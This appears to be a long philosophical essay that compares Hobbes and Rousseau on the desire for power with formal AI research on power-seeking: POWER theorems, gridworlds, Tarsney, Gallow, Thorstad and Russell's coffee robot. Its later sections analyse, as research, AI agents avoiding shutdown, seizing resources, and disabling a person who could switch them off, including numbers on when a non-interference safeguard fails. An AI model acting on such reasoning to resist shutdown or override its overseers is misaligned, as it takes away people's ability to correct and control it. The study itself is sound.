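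Hobbes thought that living in a group does not by itself produce the desire for glory. In a passage of chapter 17 reprinted in *politics state and sovereignty*, he asked why people can't live together as peacefully as bees and ants do. His first answer was that people compete continually for honour and dignity, while bees and ants don't. It is less clear whether he thought a person needs company to develop the desire. He wrote in chapter 13 that a man alone in the world could have senses and passions, but he didn't say which passions.

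### Rousseau's solitary human

In his *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men* (1754), Rousseau described the state of nature, the condition of people before society. He said his account was hypothetical reasoning, not history. He imagined a human who wanders alone through a fertile forest, eats under an oak, drinks from the nearest stream and sleeps under the same tree. This person wants food, a mate and rest, and fears pain and hunger. He might meet another human twice in his life without recognising him the second time.

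Such a person has *amour de soi*, love of oneself, the natural feeling that leads every animal to preserve itself. He does not have *amour-propre*, which leads people to think they are more important than everyone else. Rousseau argued that amour-propre depends on comparison, and that someone who regards himself as the only spectator of his own life has no inclination to compare. Without comparison, the solitary human also can't hate anybody or want revenge, since both require thinking that someone meant to slight him.

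Amour-propre plays much the same role in Rousseau's account as glory does in Hobbes's. In the *Discourse* it is almost entirely harmful. But some recent interpreters, drawing on *Emile*, Rousseau's book about education, argue that people can cultivate a healthy form of it from childhood, and that good citizens need it. If they are right, people can want others' regard without wanting to rank above them.

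Rousseau accused Hobbes of adding to natural self-preservation "a multitude of passions which are the work of society". He complained that philosophers in general talked about savage man but described social man. He thought Hobbes's own premises should have led him to the opposite conclusion, that the state of nature is the most peaceful one, because people's efforts to survive interfere least with one another there.

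He also argued that the strong could not rule the weak there. A man driven away from one tree could go to another. To make him work, the stronger man would have to watch him constantly and tie him up every night to stop him from escaping or killing his captor. This would be more trouble than the work it saved, and if a noise distracted the captor for a moment, the prisoner could escape into the forest for good. Rousseau concluded that nobody can enslave a person without first making him unable to do without someone else.

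### How domination becomes possible

In the second part of the *Discourse*, Rousseau described how people might have lost this independence. Families settled in huts near one another, and neighbours began to gather around a large tree to sing and dance. Each person watched the others and wanted to be watched. The best singers, the handsomest and the strongest won the most esteem. People began to treat an injury as a sign of contempt, which they often found harder to bear than the injury itself, so their revenge became terrible. Rousseau thought that many peoples known to Europeans had reached this stage, and that writers who called humans naturally cruel had mistaken it for humanity's original state.

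People at this stage could still make what they needed by themselves. Rousseau thought metalworking and farming changed this. Smiths now depended on farmers for wheat, and farmers on smiths for iron. Farming also led people to divide the land, and differences in strength and skill soon made some of them richer than others. The rich needed servants and the poor needed help, so a man became in a sense a slave to other people "even in becoming their master".

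Eventually private estates covered all the land, and their owners could expand only by taking land from one another. People without land had to accept food from the rich or steal it, and they could no longer leave and find food elsewhere. Rousseau considered the objection that people would have scattered to escape the violence. He answered that the earth would soon have filled up, and that people had in any case grown used to possessions that kept them together.

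In Rousseau's account, the pleasure of ruling comes late. The rich first needed other people's labour, and later came to enjoy controlling people for its own sake. Once they had discovered this pleasure, Rousseau wrote, they scorned all others and used the slaves they had to capture more, like starving wolves that have tasted human flesh and won't eat anything else. Hobbes had assumed that some people enjoy conquest, but Rousseau offered an explanation of how they might come to enjoy it, in which an instrumental goal becomes a final one.

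### How far Rousseau's objection goes

Rousseau's objection is strongest against Hobbes's claim that people fight for glory, because people who never compare themselves with others wouldn't fight over a slight. But Rousseau's state of nature also differs from Hobbes's in that food is plentiful, people are scattered, and they hardly think about the future. Any of these differences might explain the peace, and we can find out which by changing them back to Hobbes's conditions one at a time.

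Suppose a bad summer leaves only one tree with fruit, and two men find it. Neither cares what the other thinks of him, but there isn't enough for both, so the stronger drives the weaker away. This is competition as Hobbes described it, and Rousseau accepted that it could happen. In a note to the *Discourse* he wrote that people without amour-propre could do each other considerable violence when they stood to gain from it. He also believed that natural pity would stop a strong man from robbing a child or a sick old man, but only if the strong man could hope to find food elsewhere.

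Now suppose the stronger man can also plan. He expects the other to come back at night with a stone, so he attacks him first. Hobbes calls this motive diffidence, and it still requires no interest in esteem. Rousseau's solitary human avoids it partly because he rarely meets anyone and partly because his plans hardly extend to the end of the day. The argument in chapter 11 doesn't apply to him either, since someone who never thinks about next winter has no reason to secure what he will need then. Rousseau's evidence for this lack of foresight was an anecdote about Caribs who sold their cotton beds in the morning and came crying to buy them back in the evening. The anecdote is poor evidence about people without society, because people who trade already live in one.

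Rousseau answers part of Hobbes's account of diffidence. Hobbes advised the frightened man to master other people, but Rousseau showed how hard that is when they can leave. The man by the tree could kill his rival or chase him off, but he could not easily rule him. Fear gives him a reason to want power over his rival, and he can keep that power if the rival depends on him or is confined.

So Rousseau's argument supports the claim about origin only for the desire to rank above others, and even there it rests on a conjecture about human development. Competition and diffidence need other agents nearby, but no history of living with them. Rousseau comes close to saying this himself, since the early humans in his story learn to distrust one another on the rare occasions when they compete, before they have settled homes or any idea of public esteem.

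### Hobbes without scarcity, company or danger

Hobbes's argument has unstated conditions of its own. If there were plenty of everything people use, they would have no reason to fight for gain. Diffidence would weaken too, since an invader would get nothing he couldn't have had without a fight, but it would persist if some people still enjoyed conquest or their neighbours suspected that they did. The desire for glory would survive any amount of abundance, because plenty for everyone doesn't raise one person above another. Hobbes says in chapter 11 that some kings who have secured their power go on to seek fame from new conquests, though others turn to pleasure or want praise for their skill in an art.

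All three causes of quarrel disappear for a person who is alone and expects to remain so. Hobbes's more general point, that future desires need present means, still applies. He wrote in chapter 11 that anxiety about the future leads people to study the causes of things, because this knowledge helps them arrange the present to their advantage. The castaway who learns to predict droughts gains power in this way.

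A reliable protector would remove much of the reason for diffidence, and Hobbes built his political theory on this point. He thought that fear of death, love of comfort and desire for knowledge all dispose people to obey a common power, even though they give up the protection they might have won by their own efforts. People who wanted power only for safety can therefore stop seeking it. But protection is seldom complete. Hobbes asked his readers why they locked their doors at night, and their chests even inside the house, when they had laws and armed officers to protect them. Ambition can also continue under a good government. Hobbes wrote that men proud of their political wisdom seek office because without it they lose the honour of being wise.

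Rousseau distrusted the protector. In his story, a rich man who is tired of defending his property persuades his neighbours to unite under laws that will protect everyone, and they "all ran to get into their chains", believing they were securing their freedom. The agreement protects the rich man's possessions and gives the poor new burdens. Rousseau thought reasonable people would accept leaders only to defend their liberty, since the worst an enemy could do was put them at someone else's mercy.

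Rulers who protect their subjects have no protector themselves. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another, and cited their forts, border guns and spies as evidence. Rousseau agreed that governments had remained in a state of nature with one another, and thought this more deadly than the original state of nature had been for individuals.

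## Reasons for an agent on its own to gain power

Hobbes's point that people need present means to satisfy future desires applies even to someone with no rivals. Researchers in AI and philosophy have since expressed the idea mathematically to test whether an agent would have reason to gain power whatever its goal. Their main results concern an agent on its own. If these results are correct, the claim about circumstances, that reasons to seek power arise only when others are present, is false for "power to".

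### Two doors

A machine alone in a building stands in front of two doors, and whichever it goes through will lock behind it. The first door leads only to outcome A, while the second lets the machine choose between B, C and D. We don't know what the machine wants, so we draw the value it places on each outcome independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

On average, A is worth 1/2. The machine will take the best of the three outcomes behind the second door. The chance that all three are worth less than some number x is x³, so the chance that the best is worth more than x is 1 − x³. Adding up that second chance over all x from 0 to 1 gives an average of 3/4. In general, the best of n outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average. A second option therefore raises the average from 1/2 to 2/3, but a tenth raises it only from 9/10 to 10/11.

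The machine would prefer the second door with probability 3/4, because each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite and three of them are behind that door. This would still be true if all the values lay between 0.49 and 0.51, but then having three options instead of one would gain the machine only 0.005 on average. Knowing how many goals favour an option is therefore not enough to work out how much an agent would give up to get it.

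In this example, the machine knows its own goal, but we don't. If it likes A best, it has no reason to choose the second door. A machine that had yet to learn its own goal would always choose the second door, and would accept any penalty below 1/4 to do so.

The machine has a reason to choose the second door whenever its favourite outcome is behind that door. This is true even if it doesn't enjoy having options, and even though there is nobody else in the building for it to outrank or control.

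### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) extended this kind of reasoning to agents that act over many steps. It used Markov decision processes, which describe a world as a set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, moves to a new state (sometimes partly by chance) and receives a reward that depends on the state. A discount rate (γ) determines how much later rewards count. An agent with γ close to 0 gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step, while one with γ close to 1 values rewards in the distant future almost as much as those in the present.

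They defined the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in the state itself and V(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent starting there could expect. The average runs over many possible reward functions, which represent different goals. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

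If the machine in the two-door example stays permanently with whichever outcome it picks, its POWER is 1/2 just inside the first door and 3/4 just inside the second, at any discount rate. In a slightly richer example from Turner and colleagues, a shutdown state with no exit has a POWER of 1/2, and a room with two places to stay has a POWER of 2/3. In another room, where the agent can stay in one place but can visit the other only every second step, POWER is between 1/2 and 2/3.

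The definition follows a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. It measures "power to", much like the ability Morriss had in mind, and an agent on its own can have a lot of this kind of power.

### Why more options tend to win

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal rewarded only being switched off, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each goal with its permutations, which keep the same reward values but assign them to different states.

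Suppose the machine values A at 0.9, B at 0.6, C at 0.4 and D at 0.1, so it prefers the first door. If we swap the values of A and B, it prefers the second. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four outcomes. In 6 of them A gets the highest value, and in the other 18 the highest value is behind the second door. The count would be the same for any four different values, so it doesn't depend on the uniform distribution we started with.

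Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that, after some relabelling of states, everything the agent could do from one state is also possible from another. Then, whatever goals we begin with, at least as many permutations of those goals give the state with more options higher POWER as give it lower POWER. A related theorem covers the choice between two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If one part contains a relabelled copy of the other, going to the part with the copy is optimal for at least as many permutations as going to the other.

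These results hold at every discount rate, but few environments have such exact symmetries. Another theorem needs less symmetry and applies to agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to end up in parts of the world with more places to stay or more loops to repeat. Researchers often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most goals give this kind of agent a reason to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" state, while surviving keeps thousands of other states within reach. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal under most ways of scoring the game, including many that are nothing like the real one.

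*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later showed that the tendency can be stronger than a bare majority. The original proof established that, in the richer example above, at least half of the permutations of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli raised this lower bound to three-quarters, the same share as for the two doors. They suggested that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying immediately.

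Turner and colleagues presented their work partly as a reply to a suspicion they attributed to LeCun, Zador and others, that fears of power-seeking come from imagining AI systems as people. They argued that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment. Their reply succeeds on this narrow point, because the proofs don't rely on any assumptions about instincts, rivals or a history of living in groups.

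The theorems assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it acts optimally. Real AI systems rarely meet the last two conditions. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over anyway, and a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. As Turner and colleagues acknowledged, counting permutations also treats them all as equally likely, while designers usually try to choose a good goal.

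The state with the most POWER is also not always the best one to go to. In one of the paper's examples, seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, so a state can have high POWER because it is extremely good for a few goals, even if most goals are slightly easier to achieve elsewhere.

Turner and colleagues also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. Their theorems concern only one agent and do not prove this. The researchers wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower others.

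### POWER in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo computed POWER in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of square cells. On a three-by-three grid, an agent in one corner needs four steps to reach the opposite corner, but an agent in the centre can reach any cell in two. As expected, the centre has the most POWER.

In a maze, where POWER was highest depended on how far ahead the agent looked. For a short-sighted agent, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction. For a far-sighted agent, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle. One junction was at least ten steps from the bottom-right corner, while a more central one was within seven steps of every cell. Harris and Suo found the same contrast on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

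These results come from calculating the best possible behaviour for randomly drawn rewards, not from training a system, so they concern an agent's reasons rather than its actual behaviour. They do suggest that foresight matters a great deal. Unlike Rousseau's solitary human, a lone agent that plans far ahead has a reason to move to the middle of the maze even though nobody else is there to take it.

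A reader of Harris's post raised two puzzles about defining power as having options. The first was that babies should then have more power than adults, because every decision in life closes off some options. Harris agreed and proposed testing this by adding a death state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns. The second was that a machine built only to make paperclips might be useless for any other goal but would still be powerful in the ordinary sense. Harris thought that such a machine would first gather POWER and then use it up, with none left once it had turned everything it could into paperclips. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would not have this reason to use up its POWER.

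### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, wanted a version of the argument that assumed less about the agent's goals and surroundings. He left out step-by-step rewards and considered only final outcomes. He defined a *lottery* as a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. From any position, each strategy gives the agent one lottery, and the agent has more power in a position that offers a wider range of lotteries.

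Tarsney assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, so it picks the lottery with the highest average value by its own standards. He drew the agent's utilities at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never produces an agent that doesn't care what happens. He did not assume that the utilities are uniformly distributed or independent.

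Power is *weakly* convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Which of these holds depends on how we define a wider range.

One position might give more power than another by offering every lottery the other does and some more. Tarsney states in Proposition 1 that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. For example, suppose the second door led to A as well as B, C and D. No machine could do worse by choosing it. The quarter of machines that like A best would be indifferent between the doors, and if they tossed a coin, the second door would be chosen 7/8 of the time overall.

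Proposition 2 concerns positions that widen the range in every direction. For example, a machine might be able to aim for any of three outcomes but succeed only half the time, with a 1/4 chance of each of the others. More fuel would raise its chance of success to 80% and lower the chance of each other outcome to 10%. The machine does better with the fuel whichever outcome it prefers, unless it is indifferent between all three. Power of this kind is absolutely convergent, and an agent would take at least a small risk to get it.

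In Proposition 3, Tarsney relabels outcomes as Turner and colleagues did. The original two doors are an example, because the second door doesn't offer A but does offer outcomes that could take its place. Power in this looser sense is only weakly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, an agent that goes up gets outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). An agent that goes down can choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more choice, but an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1, and these preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't change this, because it only helps agents that would have gone down anyway.

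Tarsney used these results to support some of the goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If an agent could get that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as death, and usually more. Free information can't narrow an agent's choices either, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney thought the case for acquiring money and energy was less secure because it assumes they help with every possible goal.

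### When options cannot be ranked

Real choices usually involve trade-offs, with each action making some things possible and ruling others out. Tarsney proves (Proposition 5) that no measure of power can rank all the positions an agent might face and still predict what a random agent would choose.

An example with three outcomes illustrates the proof. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and each of the other two then has probability 1/2. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 expects a value of 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 expects 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Protection against the worst outcome and a better chance of the best one are different kinds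 of power, and we can't tell which an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

The difficulty mostly disappears near *absolute power*, which Tarsney defined as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position could be better for achieving it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, so an agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted unless it expected to do very well without it or the drawbacks were very large.

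Tarsney contrasted this with a complicated world much like ours, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power there is risky and can rule out other good things, such as a quiet private life, so instrumental convergence may predict rather little. Bostrom had likewise allowed that strong competitors might weaken an agent's reasons to gather resources. On this point, the claim about circumstances may be the reverse of the truth, because the presence of other agents can give an agent reasons not to seek power.

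Like Bales, Tarsney thought that power to do things need not come at anyone's expense. He imagined friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But if they wanted different toppings and would not give way, one friend could be sure of getting their choice only if the others could not prevent it.

### Whether the result is trivial

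J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objected that some definitions of power make the thesis true but uninteresting. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, it is obviously useful. Tarsney quoted this objection and conceded that his first two propositions are elementary, but replied that they still have consequences, such as a willingness to take risks for power, and that they cover more specific goals like survival and information.

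The objection also fits some definitions better than others. Gallow had in mind an agent's ability to achieve the particular ends it has. POWER measures the ability to achieve many different ends, so an agent can have a lot of POWER that is no use to it, like the machine that wants only A but is behind the second door. The claim that most goals favour having more POWER is therefore not a tautology. But the argument about AI depends on whether money, energy or computing capacity really widens an agent's options, and we can't learn that from a definition.

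Gallow also found that an agent with random desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its own desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

The bias against chance can arise because averaging two values makes a very high result less likely. Suppose an agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or an even gamble between two others, and we draw all four values uniformly as before. The gamble is best only about 29% of the time, rather than a third.

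The finding about later choices supports the two-door argument, but Gallow thought it could be weak in practice. In a reply to critics, he explained that an early choice that leads to more options belongs to more of the plans an agent might follow, which counts in its favour, but also makes the future less predictable, which counts against it. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case. In the two-door example, the machine knows what it will do behind each door, so only the first effect is present. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, challenges the finding about desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

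Gallow disagreed with Turner and Tarsney about survival. In a passage quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), he wrote that "we should not give better than even odds" to such an agent making choices that promote its own survival. This disagreement may partly come from how the models represent death. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as one state among many, so few permutations make it the best. If we treated every way the world could go after the agent's death as a separate outcome with its own random value, survival's numerical advantage would shrink or disappear. Tarsney's argument doesn't depend on how many such outcomes there are, but it assumes that an agent could survive and have no more effect on the world than if it had died.

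Gallow told his critics that they should object to his choice of probabilities for the agent's desires, and asked which ones they would use instead. One reasonable answer is that a real agent values similar worlds similarly. A robot that wants coffee delivered cares about the coffee in every world, and if nobody else will deliver it, almost all the worlds it likes are ones in which it keeps working. Survival is therefore more useful to that robot than to an agent with random desires, but this conclusion depends on knowing something about what the robot wants.

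### From having a reason to acting on it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguished three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

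Thorstad noted that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argued that a state can seek power without wanting to wipe out its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of the people who live in them.

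Even Goal Realization may need more explanation than it usually gets. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argued that arguments like Bostrom's require an account of what it is to promote a goal. For example, a machine that likes A best has no chance of getting A if it goes through the second door, but it might be quite satisfied with B. Whether going through that door promotes the machine's goals depends on whether we measure promotion by its chance of getting A or by how well it does overall.

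The first of Thorstad's three main criticisms of using Turner and colleagues' theorems in arguments about catastrophe is that the theorems mostly concern avoiding shutdown. An agent that already wanted to disempower humanity would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, but that doesn't explain why it would want to disempower humanity. An agent could also seek a better position from which to save whales or drink green tea. This criticism is correct, because the theorems concern only an agent's power to do things, not its power over others.

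He next imagined replacing the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that going in is the better choice for most goals. Either Dreamland is an easy solution to the danger, or an intelligent agent would see that its states are all much alike, in which case counting states was a poor way to predict the agent's behaviour.

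The two-door example has the same weakness. Suppose the first door led to five rooms that were identical except for the wallpaper. If we drew a separate value for each room, the machine would choose the first door 5/8 of the time. If it didn't care about wallpaper, it would choose that door only 1/4 of the time. So the count depends on which differences matter to the agent. Dreamland is a weaker objection to an argument that begins with a known goal. If there is no coffee in Dreamland, a robot that wants to fetch coffee has no reason to go there, however many states Dreamland contains.

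Thorstad's other criticism was that we may learn nothing about an agent by permuting its goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding many other crimes against her to the list would make most permutations favour crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to become a criminal. Likewise, an AI system that learns its values from reasonably good training may have had little chance of getting most of the permuted ones. Zador and LeCun made a related point, that builders choose the goals of their machines.

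This is a good reason not to treat the fraction 3/4 as a forecast of what trained systems will do. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that an agent on its own can have a reason to gain "power to". Thorstad's case that training will go well enough is less certain than his criticism of the counting. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave moral reasons. A single answer shows that the model can recognise a bad plan, but it is weak evidence about how an agent would act over a long task.

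### Agents that understand the world differently

An agent chooses its means according to its *world model*, its internal representation of how the world works. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025), a paper from Lingnan University in Hong Kong, argues that people who expect advanced AI to seek money, influence or energy tacitly assume that its world model will resemble a human one. Without that assumption, it is unclear whether an AI system would seek these kinds of power, or any kind we would recognise.

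The two-door example assumes that the machine knows what is behind each door and treats B, C and D as separate options. A machine that couldn't tell them apart would have no reason to prefer the second door. But an agent needs a fairly accurate world model to be capable. Harris wrote in reply to a reader that having a correct model of the universe, so far as one exists, should help with most goals. For example, a machine that runs on electricity but can't predict what happens when the supply fails will not be very capable, whatever concepts it uses.

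The argument is more convincing about money and political influence, which depend on human institutions, than about energy. It isn't especially reassuring either, since the Lingnan paper itself warns that an AI system with an unfamiliar world model might discover types of power that nobody had thought to guard.

### Robust plans and control of resources

Much of the argument so far has averaged over goals that an agent might have. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) calls power measured this way *goal agnostic power* and points out that it depends on an observer's ignorance of the agent's goal. This measure can help us forecast what an unknown agent will do, but the agent has its own goal and doesn't care what we think it might want.

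An agent with a fixed goal still has a reason to want options, because its plans may fail. Levinstein and Bruce Rushing compared two people taking a bus to the airport, one of whom could afford a taxi if the bus broke down. That person is more powerful because she can adapt. They called this *goal robust power*, which means being in a position to reach one's goal in many different circumstances.

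This gives a version of the two-door example that doesn't require averaging over goals. Suppose the machine values A at 0.9, B at 0.8, C at 0.7 and D at 0.6, and each outcome has a one-in-four chance of being unavailable. The first door leads only to A, so it is worth 0.9 × 3/4, or about 0.68. Behind the second door the machine can try B, then C, then D, which is worth about 0.76. It should therefore choose the second door, even though it values A most.

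Levinstein and Rushing thought an AI system with distant goals would predictably seek power in this sense, except when a fragile plan offers a small chance of extreme success. They were much less sure that it would seek *resource control power*, the ability to allocate or withhold resources that matter to humanity. They count other people's decisions and movements among these resources. Controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not qualify, because human life doesn't depend on it.

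Whether robustness requires control of such resources depends on the agent's goal and on what else it can do. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems needs to stay alive and have enough money for food and shelter. She would cross the street for 10 million dollars, but she might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. The president of the United States controls enormous resources, but the job would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press.

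One example is an AI system that wants to calculate the digits of π. It could seize chip factories and turn as much matter as possible into computers. But it might decide that a working economy, which could repair and improve its machines, is a safer source of computation than factories it has to run itself. Or it might send hardy microorganisms across the galaxy to do the calculation, because they could survive disasters that would destroy a computer. Some of these plans leave humans in control of more than others, though the microorganisms might also use resources that people need.

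Levinstein and Rushing accepted that taking control could be one of an AI system's best ways to achieve its goal if humans, or another AI system they could build, threatened it, or if it needed a raw material that people also need. It might also kill people as a side effect of some other project, as humans kill animals when they clear land. They concluded that unless we know a system's goal and the means available to it, we should be agnostic about whether it would seek power in a way that threatens humanity. Their personal estimate of the probability that it would was 25%.

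## When control of the world becomes power over others

An agent on its own can gain power to do things, but it has no one to hold power over. If other agents share its world, they may use what it needs or get in its way, so even a non-social agent may do better by controlling them.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Stuart Russell's coffee robot, from *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, is the simplest case. It can press a button to disable the person who might switch it off. Russell gave no figures, but suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that the person will stop it with probability 0.05, and that pressing the button subtracts 0.01 from that value. The robot's expected value is 0.95 if it leaves the person alone and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it presses the button, which guarantees delivery, so it presses the button.

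Suppose the robot faces a loose branch instead of a person, and the branch will fall on it with probability 0.05 unless it gives up 0.01 to prop the branch up. The robot can again expect 0.95 if it does nothing and 0.99 if it acts, so it props up the branch. It has the same reason to act in both cases, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone else being there. But the robot ends up with power over somebody only in the first case. It doesn't need a drive for dominance to get that power, because the person matters to it only as something that might stop it.

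Russell wrote that the robot would press the button however small the chance of being switched off. That is true if pressing it doesn't reduce the robot's utility. If pressing it reduces utility by 0.01 and getting the coffee is worth 1, the robot would press it only if the chance of being switched off is above 1%. If the coffee were worth 10, the robot would press it at any chance above 0.1%.

The robot can treat the two cases differently if it also places some value, w, on not interfering with people. Pressing the button is then worth 0.99 − w, so the robot leaves the person alone if w is greater than 0.04. It still props up the branch, since that interferes with nobody. LeCun had something like w in mind when he said that simple terms in the objective would prevent the behaviour Russell described. He compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes.

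It is difficult to choose how large w should be. With w at 0.05, the robot leaves the person alone when the chance of being stopped is 5%. If the chance rises to 10%, leaving the person alone is worth 0.90 and pressing the button is worth 0.94, so the robot presses it. The safeguard therefore fails when the person is most likely to want to stop the robot. A strict ban on interfering would not have this weakness, but its designers would have to decide what counts as interference. For example, they would have to decide whether Zador's force field around the off switch counts, since it touches nobody.

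Tarsney pointed out that an agent might be averse to seeking power, but that if we know nothing about its preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely. In the coffee example, an attraction would make w negative. A robot that valued controlling the person at 0.02 would give up 0.01 to do so even if the person had no chance of stopping it. We might therefore be able to tell a dominance drive from an instrumental reason by removing the threat and seeing whether the agent still tries to take control.

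Zador's objection about retaliation also changes the calculation. Suppose that if the robot presses the button, there is a probability q that other people will destroy it before it delivers the coffee. Pressing is then worth 0.99 − q, and the robot leaves the person alone if q is above 0.04. A 4% risk of retaliation has the same effect as a w of 0.04, but only while people are able to retaliate. The threat can also make things worse. A person who knows how the robot will reason may try to switch it off first, out of the distrust that Hobbes called diffidence, and this gives the robot more reason to press the button.

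In the same debate, Russell proposed a different kind of safeguard, which was to build machines that are uncertain about their objectives and so avoid disturbing parts of the world whose value is unclear. For example, the robot might believe that the person would stop it only if the coffee were about to do some harm, which would make delivering it worth −1. Pressing the button then has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.89. Leaving the person alone has an expected value of 0.95, so the robot does that even if it places no separate value on not interfering. This works only if the robot takes the person's decision as evidence about what the coffee is worth. If it thinks the coffee would still be worth more than 0.2 when the person wants to stop it, it presses the button.

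### When one player's gain is another's loss

So far, the person has had a fixed chance of stopping the robot. In a game, each player's best choice depends on what the others do, so a measure of power must take the other players into account. Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Alexander Turner supervised, extended POWER to games. He defined a player's power as the best result it could expect if the others kept their current strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have.

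By this definition, people can gain or lose power without any change in themselves. Stavrianos gave the example of someone working on a team project, who has the most power if her teammates do whatever she asks and the least if they do all they can to sabotage her. In most real teams, people have their own aims, which partly overlap with hers.

In a *constant-sum game*, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c, so whatever one player gains, the others lose. Stavrianos and Turner proved that the players' powers in such a game add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

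Whatever strategies the players use, their average rewards add up to c, because their rewards add up to c every time they play. Each player could keep its current strategy, so its power, the best average reward it could get, is at least as large as its current average reward. Adding this up over all the players shows that their powers total at least c. The total equals c only if every player's power equals its average reward, which means that no player could do better by changing its own strategy and the players are in a Nash equilibrium. If a player might have any of several goals, the same comparison holds for each goal and so for the average over those goals.

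In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they don't. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so c is 1. If both choose heads or tails at random with even odds, neither can do better than win half the time, so each has a power of 1/2 and their powers add up to 1.

Now suppose Ben always shows heads, while Anna still chooses at random. Anna could win every round by always showing heads, so her power is 1, although she still wins only half the time. Ben's power is 1/2, because against a random choice he wins half the time whatever he does. Their power adds up to 1 + 1/2, and the extra 1/2 is an opportunity Anna isn't using.

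Stavrianos thought that the players' total power tends to fall as they play better, because each loses the chance to exploit the others' mistakes. But the total can also rise when one player improves. If Anna notices Ben's habit and starts showing heads every time, she wins every round, but she is now predictable too, so Ben could win every round by switching to tails. Each player now has a power of 1, which raises the total to 2. The total falls to 1 only when neither player can exploit a mistake by the other.

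Stavrianos drew from the theorem the general idea of *power scarcity*, the condition in which one agent's gain in power tends to be another's loss. Suppose Anna finds a way to see Ben's coin before she chooses, but only in one round out of five. If both play as well as they can, she wins all of those rounds and half of the rest, so her power rises from 0.5 to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Anna may have no wish to outrank Ben or control him. She wants pennies, but in this game anything that helps her get them takes power away from him. Ben also has a reason to pay for a screen to hide his coin, though the screen doesn't create more pennies.

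Stavrianos suggested that this is why agents might not fight over resources until they become fairly advanced. Two beginners at chess may both have the power to win, since a perfect player could beat either of them, but two perfect players can't both have that power.

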